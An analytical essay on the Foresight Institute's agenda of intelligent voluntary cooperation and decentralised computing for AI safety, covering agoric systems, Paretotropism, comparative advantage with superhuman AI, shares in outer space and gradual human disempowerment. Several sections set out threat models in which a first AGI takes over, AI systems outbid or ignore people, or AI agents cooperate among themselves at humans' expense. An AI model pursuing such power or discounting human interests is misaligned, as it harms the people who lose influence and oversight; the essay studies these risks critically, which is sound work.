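# Intelligent Cooperation and Decentralised Computing as Research Agendas for AI Safety

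## The two ideas and how they came to be joined

Intelligent cooperation is an approach to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that relies on agreements and mutual checks among many people and many AI systems, rather than on one well-behaved system or one responsible authority. The name comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has supported work on powerful technologies since 1987. The fuller phrase, "intelligent voluntary cooperation", refers to arrangements in which people, institutions and AI systems deal with one another only by consent, and so solve problems none could solve alone. Foresight now pairs intelligent cooperation with decentralised computing, meaning computing that many parties own, house or control between them.

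The approach makes two claims. The first is that people can make AI safe by extending to it the rules they already use to live together, such as property, contracts and the right to refuse a deal. The second is that this requires computing power to be spread among many owners, so that no laboratory or government can cut off everyone else's access.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting it along the way. Running the model means computing an answer to a request, which leaves the numbers unchanged. Both take compute (processing hardware and its running time), but in vastly different amounts. Training a new version of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, costs billions of dollars in total, according to Konwinski (2026) in *Concentration of power in AI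 is a risk, not a solution*, while an ordinary workstation can run many smaller models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Such models let people run AI privately even if they have no hope of training it.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. The problem is most frightening if the system becomes a singleton, a single agent or organisation powerful enough to decide the world's future unopposed, because that future then depends on the singleton having the right goals. Proponents of intelligent cooperation want a multipolar world, in which several powers exist and none can overrule the rest, and they think humanity has long experience of living in one.

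### From software markets to a book

The oldest papers in this lineage address an engineering problem. In 1988 Mark Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT and known for his writing on nanotechnology, published three papers on what they called agoric systems, after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Computers were becoming networks of varied machines running software by many authors for many users. *Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed that such software coordinate itself by buying and selling.

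*Markets and Computation* proposes treating every piece of software, large or small, as an "object". No object can read or tamper with the inside of another, and objects exchange information, access rights and resources only by mutual consent. Processor time and storage have owners, who charge for their use. An object passes these costs on to the object it is serving, perhaps with a royalty added, until the human user pays the total. Objects can then use prices to determine whether a job is worth the resources it would take, without any part of the system needing complete information about the whole. The paper openly borrows its case for this design from the economist Friedrich Hayek, arguing that the relevant knowledge is scattered among thousands of programmers and that no central scheduler could gather it.

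Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because for small enough transactions the overhead of negotiating and keeping accounts outweighs the benefit. They judged markets by their results and did not claim that simple programs deserve freedom. They also noticed a difference between software and society that became important later, which is that a computer system can make a rule impossible to break, whereas a legal system can only punish someone who breaks it. Their work already touched on AI. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compared biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, as ways of producing systems more competent than any that people can design directly.

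Nearly thirty years later, Miller turned this into an argument about catastrophe in a paper with Christine Peterson, a co-founder of Foresight, and Allison Duettmann, now its chief executive. The Foresight Institute presented the paper at a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 27–29 March 2017. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* criticises a scenario of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined in the paper as an AI that exceeds people at every intellectual task) suddenly takes over and pursues whatever goal it has. Bostrom's remedy was to give it the right goal. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed instead that anyone able to constrain such a machine should use that ability to set up many AGIs, serving different parties, with checks and balances among them. They based this on the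 view that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence, one that tends to move by Pareto-preferred steps, which are changes that make at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. They say more than once that it does this "imperfectly", an important qualification because a bargain that suits both of its parties may still hurt a third.

Two other parts of the 2017 paper bear on what came later. Peterson and colleagues insisted that trustworthy computer security has to come first, because AGIs will keep to agreed rules only to the extent that the machines enforcing them are secure. They also expected human skills to lose most or all of their economic value once AGI arrived. Voluntary exchange provides for people only while they have something to offer, so people would then need capital. The paper took up a proposal of Drexler's called Inheritance Day,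 on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. The remedy is odd, but the worry behind it is serious and is probably the closest the paper comes to the later interest in who owns computers.

The seminar group that developed these ideas began in 2021, though it is often dated to around 2020. The Foresight Institute lists talks by the same three authors on 26 and 30 March 2020, the first entitled "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation" and the second contrasting voluntary cooperation with top-down control, but the group was one of four that it announced for launch in 2021. King (2021), *Intelligent Cooperation*, the report on the group's first year, has dated sessions from 8 February 2021, when the economist Robin Hanson spoke on how values drift and Miller on civilisation's tendency towards Pareto-preferred change. The monthly talks followed the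 chapters of a book in progress and included Vernon Smith on how markets discover prices, Daniel Ellsberg on nuclear war, and Gernot Heiser on an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security.

Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, the summary of the group's introductory meeting, records its view of AI. The speakers held that the usual framing of AI risk misdescribed what engineers were doing, which was building many intelligent systems for particular tasks, in a society that adapts to the systems as they adapt to it. As these systems grew more intelligent, they would, like people, pursue goals in surroundings largely shaped by other agents. AI systems do now work among other agents, as the speakers expected, but a handful of general-purpose models do much of the work, and Konwinski describes access to the compute for training such models as increasingly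 scarce. Anyone who wants power to stay dispersed therefore has to ask where the hardware is, because a few general models will not have many makers by default, as many specialised systems more or less would have.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022) published *Gaming the future* after putting chapters online for readers to criticise and discussing them in a weekly book club. The book addresses three questions: how civilisation can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both in light of AI. A revised and much simplified version, *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), followed on the forum LessWrong in a sequence dated 25 October 2024. Duettmann offered it as background to both Foresight's AI grants and "d/acc", a movement that aims to speed up technologies which favour defence and keep power dispersed. The movement is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a founder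 of the blockchain network Ethereum.

The 2024 summary is more cautious about blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly without a central bookkeeper. The original overview, Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, says that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and that smart contracts (agreements written as programs that carry themselves out) "democratize the right of contract". The 2024 summary omits the first phrase and says only that smart contracts "might" democratize this right. The core argument, from differing values to voluntary dealings to a more intelligent civilisation, is almost word for word the same.

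### Where the hardware came in

Foresight put compute at the front of its programme with its Nodes, hubs that combine office space, grants and a private computing cluster. Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* cited the risk that compute, talent and decision-making would become centralised in ways that could harm both innovation and safety. An earlier call for projects, Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, listed AI for security first and private AI second. The current call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, open until 31 October 2026, lists "Local Compute" first, followed by "Coordination and accountability" and AI-driven science. Local compute here means hardware owned and physically controlled by the people or communities who use it, which Foresight hopes will let them keep some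 say over their lives in the next ten years.

Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* argues for owning machines rather than renting them because renting is a security problem, prices are rising and access may not last. It says that open models have become good enough for serious work, so hardware is now what independent researchers lack. It also says that AI needs evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) outside the companies that build it.

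These are decent reasons for researchers to have their own computers, but they don't show that safe AI requires widely distributed computing power. A few dozen well-equipped independent groups could do all the work the call sets out for them even if three companies held nearly all the compute. The main call describes its parts as "connected layers" but mostly doesn't explain how they connect.

### Neighbouring programmes

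The oldest related field is what most people mean by alignment research, the effort to make a single model obedient. Foresight's work concerns what happens among many systems, some of which will not do what they should. A multipolar world would presumably still need alignment research, since an agent that ignores its own user is a poor party to any contract.

Research on cooperative AI is much closer, and the names are easy to confuse. It studies how to make agents cooperate, whoever owns them and whether they run in a company's data centre or on a home computer. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity set up to build the field, has 2026 seminars on reputation among agents and on their capacity to persuade, deceive and coerce each other. The two communities share speakers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose work raises a difficulty for the Foresight view. In the workshop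 *Cooperative AI* (2020) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she argued that preferences, two-sided commitments and reciprocity cannot by themselves account for human cooperation, which depends on rules that third parties enforce. If she is right, cooperation among AIs requires both consent between the parties to a deal and somebody to maintain the group's rules, including for members who would rather not be bound by them.

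Most people who say "decentralized AI" mean blockchain-based AI, according to the Institute for Decentralized AI, a research project spread over Oxford, Stanford and Austin that works mainly on other things. Blockworks' *A small group of tech giants are holding AI's future hostage* argues, as other supporters of the blockchain approach do, for pooling computing power across a global network, which they expect to be cheaper and more resilient. Foresight's writers have long been interested in blockchains, largely because thieves' relentless attacks test the software that runs on them. But local compute doesn't require a blockchain, since a computer on a researcher's desk running an open-weight model fully qualifies.

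### Cooperation and decentralisation are separate

Neither of the two ideas implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. Agents that trade and keep promises need not belong to many owners, and many owners may not get along.

*Markets and Computation*, the 1988 proposal, already covers the first case. If the end user also owns all the machines, the currency circulates inside the system, which adds some overhead and, one hopes, improves coordination. Every object still bargains and deals only by consent, but one owner can turn the whole system off. A large AI company could run a million such agents this way, and power would be as concentrated as before.

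Peterson and colleagues give an example of the reverse case. Ethereum is a general-purpose computer run jointly by many independent participants, none of whom controls it. In 2016 an attacker found a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum, and drained about 60 million dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency. The network itself worked as designed, and a great many people's machines carried out the theft. Undoing it took a collective decision to rewrite the record, which Peterson and colleagues call a terrible precedent. The Institute for Decentralized AI, which favours decentralisation, also warns that a decentralised AI system gives malicious users openings, and that any large system of this kind will fail if a few of them can turn it to their own ends by hacking or bribery.

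Whether agents will cooperate well and whether ownership should be dispersed are separate questions, and an answer to one is not evidence about the other. An argument about dependence could connect them. In one version, the Institute for Decentralized AI argues that sharing decisions about an AI system is not enough if one company or foreign government controls all the compute the system needs. Applied to voluntary cooperation, the argument would be that consent means little unless a party can refuse, and that someone whose AI runs entirely on another's hardware can lose it for refusing. This seems right, but it applies more to running models than to training them. Foresight's typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 can help a group own the machines on which it runs a model, but the next frontier model will cost billions to train, and whoever pays for it will decide whether to release the weights.

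## Voluntary cooperation as an alternative to one aligned superintelligence

Foresight's writers care about dispersed hardware because of an older argument, which concerns why the world should have many AI systems dealing by consent instead of one system with the right goals. Peterson and colleagues made part of that argument in 2017 and the rest in their book. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

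1. People's values differ, the values of future minds will differ more, and nobody can safely combine them into one goal for a machine to pursue.
2. Dealings that all parties enter freely tend to be Pareto-preferred.
3. Civilisation consists largely of such dealings. It already solves problems that no member could solve alone, and it roughly serves the people in it.
4. AI systems can join civilisation under the same rules.
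5. Strengthening those rules is therefore safer than building one agent and trying to give it the right goals.

Each premise has exceptions, as Peterson, Miller and Duettmann acknowledge when they call voluntary dealing a "rule of thumb". The argument can fail even if every premise is true most of the time, because the exceptions may be exactly the cases in which one party is an AI far more capable than the other.

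### A direction of growth but no goal

Miller calls civilisation's supposed tendency to move by Pareto-preferred steps "Paretotropism". *Meet the Players*, the first chapter of the book's LessWrong version, compares it to phototropism, the way a plant grows towards light without a plan. According to *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Foresight Institute's notes on his seminar with Robin Hanson, Miller stopped using an earlier term, "paretotopia", because it implies a state that people could reach, whereas he meant a motion. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk for an audience of effective altruists, spoke instead of futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. Drexler wants people to recognise such futures and agree to pursue them, while Miller thinks civilisation is already moving in a Pareto-preferred direction.

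A utility function scores every possible state of the world, and an agent that has one picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest score. The AGI in Bostrom's scenario is such an agent. Peterson and colleagues hold that civilisation has no utility function, because its course results from a vast number of bargains between people who want different things. They think this is what makes civilisation safe. A machine that maximises one score has a reason to override everyone who stands in its way, whereas a compromise changes when enough of the parties object to it.

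A civilisation without a goal can still do harm. Evolution has no goal either, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores dystopian scenarios in which it continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation. The direction in which a civilisation grows also depends on who is bargaining. While people supply most of the work and most of the demand, it will grow towards what people want. If they come to supply little of either, civilisation may continue to move by mutually agreed steps, but the agreements will be between other parties.

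### Why not one set of goals

The first argument against a single well-designed agent is that nobody has a scale for comparing gains and losses between an ordinary person and a mind that can change its speed or make temporary copies of itself. If a change brings Alice a gain of ten and Bob a loss of three, the world is better off by seven only if both numbers are on the same scale. *Meet the Players* therefore proposes to drop the sum and use only the preferences that each party reveals by its choices. Dropping the sum also makes practical sense, because Bob will fight a change that makes him worse off, whatever the total. If he expects Alice to force it on him, he has a reason to attack first.

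Peterson and colleagues object that Bostrom's approach makes safety depend on solving open problems in moral philosophy. Designers who want to give a machine the right goal must first work out what people want or ought to want, and philosophers have disagreed about that for thousands of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares Bostrom's general view, had suggested a more modest "Task AI" with less freedom of action, but he called even this "insanely difficult". Peterson and colleagues borrow their reply from the philosopher Karl Popper. Political thinkers used to ask who should rule, and made progress once they asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

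Another objection to the single agent, which doesn't depend on values, is that trying to build it could provoke a war long before the plan works. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, points out that several countries have nuclear weapons and would try to stop a rival from building something that could take over the world. If they believed a takeover was near, they would have an incentive to attack first, even if the machine is impossible to build.

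These are good reasons not to have one machine enforce everybody's values. But a system of voluntary dealings still has to settle some hard questions before the first deal, such as who counts as a party and who owns what at the start. Peterson and colleagues would probably reply that crude answers are good enough. They favour "depessimizing", or avoiding the worst outcomes instead of looking for the best one, and their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers chiefly wanted to prevent tyranny. That example supports them up to a point, but it also shows how a bargain can harm people excluded from making it, since the Constitution left slavery in place for more than seventy years.

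### What consent leaves out

Miller explains Paretotropism with diagrams that leave out the third parties whom a bargain may hurt. Each diagram has one axis for Alice and one for Bob. When someone at the seminar asked how other people's situations affect one's own, the answer in the Foresight Institute notes was that the diagram depends on the actors being independent. *Meet the Players* defends this assumption by arguing that most people don't know each other, and that most of their activities aren't strongly connected to most others.

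Ordinary competition already breaks that assumption. When a second baker opens a shop on a street, he deals only with willing customers, but the first baker loses half her income. Giving her a veto would mean that hardly any economic change could go ahead, but without one, deals that everyone involved entered freely can leave her worse off. Most legal systems sensibly let the newcomer open his shop but forbid him to burn down hers. That distinction comes from law and custom, and no agreement between him and his customers could supply it. Peterson and colleagues write that voluntary interactions tend to benefit participants "without involuntarily harming non-participants", but deciding which harms count as involuntary requires a theory of who has a right to what.

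Unequal bargaining power is a separate problem. If a man dying of thirst trades his house for a bottle of water, both he and the seller are better off, so the deal passes the test. The test compares a deal only with what would have happened without it, so someone with terrible alternatives will be better off even on very bad terms. A participant in the seminar asked how unequal bargaining power would change the diagrams. The notes record only that it would be interesting to see such diagrams.

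People do not accept every deal that leaves them better off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People often reject offers such as one token out of ten as unfair, even though one token is better than none. *Meet the Players* treats this as a human habit that limits what voluntary cooperation can achieve. A reader's comment below the chapter argues, more convincingly, that refusal may be sound policy because someone who accepts one token can expect the same offer from then on. The reply accepts this point and recommends voluntary cooperation "whether or not it leads to pareto-preferred outcomes". This is a bigger concession than it looks, because if good outcomes are a frequent benefit of voluntary cooperation rather than the reason for it, it needs another defence, most likely that it prevents conflict.

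In the essay *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Drexler (2024) argued that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce greed even when the parties still have to divide them. If two parties each hold half the total and it grows by half, an equal split gives each of them 1.5 times what it had. A 90 per cent share would give the greedier one 2.7 times, which may well be worth a fight. If the total grows a thousandfold, the figures are 1,000 times and 1,800 times, and few people would risk a ruinous war for the difference.

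This conclusion depends more on psychology than on mathematics. Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. On that scale, raising one's share from 50 to 90 per cent adds as much value after a thousandfold expansion as before it. A footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges this problem and replies that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. That is true of most people, but perhaps not of those who start wars, and no one knows whether it would be true of an AI. Drexler also grants that the wish for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes.

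### Civilisation's record

Miller and Drexler suggested in 1988 measuring the intelligence of anything by putting it in a box and passing problems and rewards through a window. Duettmann (2025) describes the same test in *Skim the Manual*. A box of algae and fish solves very few problems, a box with a person in it solves more, and one containing an industrial civilisation solves vastly more. She adds Leonard Read's example of the pencil, which no single person knows how to make, although thousands of strangers in different countries make pencils together. These examples are hard to dispute, but the test does not measure how well a society serves its members. The Roman Empire would also have done well, although a good part of its population was enslaved.

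As evidence of service to members, Duettmann points mainly to living standards. Around 1820, nine people in ten lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. Literacy and health have also improved enormously, and almost anyone would count these changes as gains. It is less clear how much voluntary exchange contributed to them, since governments built many of the schools and sewers with compulsory taxes.

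Duettmann's evidence on violence is weaker. She writes that prehistoric societies were extraordinarily violent, that violent deaths have since fallen relative to population and more recently in absolute numbers, and that the major powers have not fought one another for some time. She adds that the decline "hasn't been perfect, especially more recently". The prehistoric estimates are open to dispute because they come from a limited number of excavated skeletons and from comparisons with modern foragers, neither of which is a random sample of prehistoric life. The recent decline is also disputable, because a few enormous wars account for most war deaths and decades without one may be luck. If such wars broke out once a century on average, about half of all seventy-year periods would still pass without one.

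Even a real decline in violence would not prove that dealings had become more voluntary, because a well-policed dictatorship can have very few murders. Peterson and colleagues themselves attribute the absence of nuclear war since 1945 partly to non-proliferation treaties and the monitoring that supports them. Fear of retaliation was presumably another major reason.

The treatment of animals is the most awkward case for the claim that civilisation treats its members well, and the book itself brings it up. According to the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, the strangeness of animals enriches people's lives, and the "atrocities" people commit against animals result from the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Humans, unlike animals, have a chance to set voluntary boundaries with the intelligences that come after them, because humans will create those intelligences.

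That explanation leaves out why nobody offered animals an arrangement. Animals cannot negotiate, but neither can newborn babies, whom most societies protect because people love them. People farm pigs because they get more from killing a pig than from leaving it alone. Institutions result from these motives more than they create them. The treatment of animals therefore suggests that a weak party's fate depends heavily on what the strong party wants, which raises the question about goals that the argument was meant to avoid.

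### AI systems under the same rules

The Foresight Institute chapter argues that people need not worry about what future intelligences want, as long as those intelligences pursue their goals in a world where many powers interact voluntarily. On this view, an AI that wants resources, or wants to go on existing, is no threat if it can get these things only by making a deal. As support, Peterson and colleagues point to states and large institutions, which they regard as superintelligences that civilisation has already learned to live with.

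Institutions are an imperfect precedent for AI systems. A company depends on employees, who can resign, testify against it or work slowly, and on customers, without whom it goes bankrupt. An AI system may have no employees, and its customers may be other AI systems. The book acknowledges that individuals are an imperfect precedent too. Contracts between people leave many gaps, which people fill with informal norms that work because most of us feel shame and are poor at hiding our motives. The Foresight Institute chapter predicts that it will be difficult to build agents with anything equivalent, and warns that AI agents could cooperate more effectively than people because they may be better at making binding commitments. The claim that AIs could get what they want only by trading also assumes that somebody could stop an AI from simply taking it, and that no AI would grow so large that it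 no longer needed the others.

Equal rules can also lead to very unequal results. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story, set in 2030, in which fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Robots soon do almost all economically valuable work and become the main customers too. People become a minority of the electorate, with little political power even if they vote as a bloc. No one has to break a rule for this to happen. The story is hypothetical, with no probability attached, and letting AIs own property and sign contracts but not vote could prevent its outcome. However, people and AIs would then live under different rules, and someone would have to enforce the difference.

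### Whether a superior AI would trade with people

AIs may eventually outcompete people at everything, as the Foresight Institute chapter concedes. Its answer is the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at every task can gain by specialising in one and trading for the rest. How much this is worth depends on the numbers. Take an AI and a person who can each make either designs or reports:

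| | Designs per hour | Reports per hour | What one design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 report |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 4 reports |

The AI makes designs a hundred times faster than the person and writes reports twenty-five times faster. But it gives up only one report for each design it makes, whereas the person gives up four. Suppose the person switches from designs to reports for an hour. Together they now have one fewer design and four more reports. The AI then makes the missing design in 36 seconds, giving up one report, so they end up with as many designs as before and three more reports.

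Trade produces a gain however far ahead the AI is, provided that the two rates of exchange differ, but the AI's gain is tiny. The AI could make three reports by itself in 1.8 minutes. If, for each hour the person works, it spends longer than that explaining the job, checking the results and arranging payment, it does better alone and the trade ends. This limit, equal to 27 seconds for each report the person makes, assumes that the AI keeps the entire gain. If the person gets half, the limit falls to 54 seconds an hour.

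As the AI gets faster, it can spend even less time dealing with the human before trade stops being worthwhile. If it becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, specialisation still yields three extra reports for each hour of human work, but the AI can now make three reports itself in about one second. When two people trade, the trouble of dealing with each other is usually small compared with what they gain. When one party is thousands of times faster than the other, that trouble could easily cancel out the gain.

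This calculation does not apply to some human services. People may go on wanting care, sport or conversation from other people, and a machine cannot provide these faster because it is not a person. The Foresight Institute chapter also raises the hope that AI, biotechnology and neurotechnology will strengthen people's own abilities, so that AIs would be dealing with enhanced humans. Continued demand for human services seems likely enough, but it would mostly move money between people and bring in little from outside. Enhancement would change the figures in the table, but there would still be an allowance for the cost of dealing, and it would remain small unless the enhancement were enormous.

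Gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose that running the AI costs $10 an hour, and that it can make four reports, an hour's work for a person, for 40 cents. No buyer with access to the AI will then pay a person more than 40 cents for that hour. If she spent the hour on a design instead, she would earn 10 cents. Specialising in reports can therefore quadruple her income, but 40 cents an hour is still far below a living wage. As computing gets cheaper, the most that buyers will pay her also falls.

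Comparative advantage implies that a person will do no worse by trading than by refusing to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on either. Someone who refuses needs her own land, tools and energy, and the owners of AI systems may have driven up the price of all three. Draught horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

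### Shares in space instead of wages

Peterson and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2017, so they wanted people to own capital by the time AGI left their skills worth little or nothing. Capital would then earn extraordinary returns, because an economy productive enough to make human skill irrelevant would also grow extremely fast. They cite Hanson's scenario of an economy that doubles in weeks. If it doubled every month, capital that grew at the same rate would multiply about four thousandfold in a year. The people in danger are those who own no capital when this period begins.

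Inheritance Day, an equal distribution of outer space that they adopt from Drexler, would provide that stake. They prefer it to redistributing existing property because current owners would have less reason to resist. They also prefer it to homesteading, in which land goes to whoever first occupies and develops it, because people would waste effort racing to get there. Each person would receive a few tradeable rights immediately, while a trust would hold most of the rest and release them gradually, as rich families do for their children, so that nobody could lose everything through an early mistake. There would be only one distribution, and later generations would depend on what their elders passed on.

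Their closest precedent is post-communist Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers for funds that held shares in privatised state companies. To show how much is available, they quote the investor Jaan Tallinn, who calculated that one galaxy would provide fifty star systems for every person alive.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to define an equal share. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but billions of people would have to divide asteroids and galaxies that they value very differently. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, so no state currently has these resources to give away. Finally, people could use a right to part of an asteroid to pay for food only if somebody wanted to buy it, and buyers would have to expect that they could reach the asteroid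 and that others would respect their title.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. AI systems or their owners would probably reach the asteroids first, while most of the people with titles to them remained on Earth. Duettmann's account of why rules last offers a partial answer. A party that weakens a rule in order to cheat also makes it easier for others to cheat, so each has an interest in keeping the rule strong. Pensioners already live off property that stronger people could take but mostly don't. But the strong parties decide whom the rule protects. Human landowners respect each other's property but not the territories of foxes, and AI systems could likewise respect one another's property without respecting people's.

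### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) agrees with Peterson and colleagues that society has served people largely because it needed them, but draws a much darker conclusion. Gradual disempowerment is a permanent loss of human influence that happens in small steps, without a sudden leap in AI or any conspiracy among machines. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures satisfy human wants as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so any system that neglects people's basic needs will eventually collapse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the more important safeguard in the economy, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

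The dependence is strong in the United States. Their figures put labour's share of GDP at about 60 per cent, hardly changed in over a century, and consumer spending at around 70 per cent. If machines replace the workers, wages stop, and most of that spending power disappears unless there is massive redistribution.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require force at any step. Firms that keep people in charge of investment and supply chains lose business to firms that let faster AI systems decide. Workers who expect a machine to take over a task stop learning it and employers stop teaching it, which speeds up the change. Companies use the profits to buy political and cultural influence, which they can use to remove the remaining protections for human jobs. Most of these steps are voluntary deals, and some may be Pareto-preferred at the time. Paretotropism could therefore describe the early stages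 of the same process that ends in gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through capital or a basic income, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

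Owning capital doesn't prevent the relative kind. In the earlier example of an economy that doubles every month, if human owners spend a tenth of their gains while AI systems with their own assets reinvest everything, the human owners are about two thousand times richer after a year. But the ratio of their holdings to those of the AI systems falls to 54 per cent of its starting value in that year, and to less than 5 per cent after five years. Inheritance Day could therefore fully succeed as a source of income and still leave people with almost no say.

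Whether that would be a disaster depends on what people could still do about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People delegate decisions all the time without losing anything important, provided they can still change the objectives, the rules or who is in charge. By this standard, wealthy shareholders are not permanently disempowered if they can still vote out a government, but they very nearly are if their titles last only as long as someone else finds them convenient.

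*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, compares a state that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil. Either can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their work, so the paper urges governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to do so. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are governed. Those citizens' situation is a closer match for relative disempowerment, which can be fairly comfortable while it lasts.

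The process may begin well before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with people who work with AI assistants. If those assisted people let the AI's judgement replace their own but still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the fullest reply, and argues that this whole literature overlooks society. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it. People organise when they feel threatened, and other people organise against them. Expectation alone can set this off, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička thinks the approach of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before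 the technology arrives, and finds it implausible that people would slide into powerlessness without meaningful opposition.

He is probably right that there would be a fight. Whether people would win depends on when it started, since a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth to hide the shift in power while unions lose their leverage. To succeed, the fight would have to start early, when most people still had jobs and the danger looked hypothetical.

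The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for "A-corps", companies with human owners through which AI systems would act. It answers the charge that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Both replies are a problem for the argument from civilisation, even if they succeed against Kulveit and colleagues. A majority that taxes AI companies, reserves jobs for people or denies AIs the vote is using coercion, and it applies different rules to people and machines. If civilisation needs such measures to keep serving its human members, then voluntary dealing under common rules is not enough, and politics matters more than Peterson, Miller and Duettmann allow.

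### The comparison with a single agent

A single superintelligence with the right goals would avoid the competition that drives gradual disempowerment because it would have no rivals. It could leave people in charge of things they do badly without being outcompeted. But if its makers got the goals slightly wrong, people would have nothing to bargain with and nobody else to turn to. The work of Kulveit and colleagues does not help in choosing between these two dangers. They hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

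Peterson and colleagues propose setting up many AGIs instead of constraining one. Surprisingly, they agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a gradual one, though a gradual one would suit their proposal much better. The proposal is a good reply to people who are confident that they could control the first AGI and want to use that control to install a benevolent ruler. It offers much less to people who doubt that anyone could control it, because a developer who cannot give a machine the right goal probably cannot make it share power either.

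## Contracts and commitments between people and AI agents

A world that relies on voluntary dealings is limited by the deals its members manage to make. The Foresight Institute chapter on AI names three obstacles to making them: finding the right partner, agreeing on terms, and getting everyone to keep their promises. Economists call the time, money and trouble involved transaction costs. If those costs exceed the gain from a deal, nobody makes it, even if it would otherwise leave both sides better off. The chapter expresses hope that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, will make many more deals worthwhile.

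### What an assistant can save

A school librarian with $8,000 to spend on twenty refurbished laptops could most easily delegate the search to an AI assistant, which can compare hundreds of sellers overnight, whereas she might look at five. But sellers have assistants too. Once an offer costs almost nothing to send, she may receive thousands, many of them misleading, which makes knowing whom to trust more valuable.

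The chapter suggests bargaining software that asks both parties to rate possible terms, such as price, payment date and cancellation rights, and then proposes packages that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Suppose that a second year of warranty is worth $600 to the librarian and costs the seller $200, while delivery in three weeks instead of one saves the seller $300 and costs the librarian $100 in inconvenience. If they make both changes and leave the price alone, the librarian is $500 better off and the seller $100, gains they might have missed by negotiating only over the price.

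To find this package, the software needs information about what each term is worth to her, which a seller could use against her. If he learns that she can pay $8,000, he has little reason to accept $7,000. Her assistant therefore has to keep her limit secret. If both sides use one program to mediate, neither should control it. She also has to decide what the assistant may do without asking. It might request quotes freely but need her approval before it signs or pays.

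Deals among many people are harder. Duettmann calls it "extraordinarily difficult" to design ways for a large number of people to find each other, bargain and enforce the result. Assurance contracts help by letting people pledge money for a shared project and get it back if too few others join. Suppose that repairing a private road costs $9,000 and is worth $300 to each of forty households. If all forty pledge $225, each gains $75, but a household that expects the plan to fail has no reason to pledge. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that, if the pledges fall short, the organiser pay a small sum, say $10, to everyone who pledged. If the plan needs all forty households, each is then better off pledging whatever the others do. If it needs only thirty-six, at $250 each, a household may hold back in the hope of being one of the four that pay nothing. AI assistants could make pledging effortless,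 but they would not remove the temptation to let others pay.

### Keeping promises by program

The Foresight Institute chapter proposes dealing with broken promises by using agents whose code both parties can read. In its example, Alice and Bob are sharing a piece of work. Alice's agent will transfer her part as soon as Bob contributes his, and Bob's agent will release his part within an hour of receiving hers. Both rules look trustworthy, but if the agents have no others, neither will act, because each is waiting for the other.

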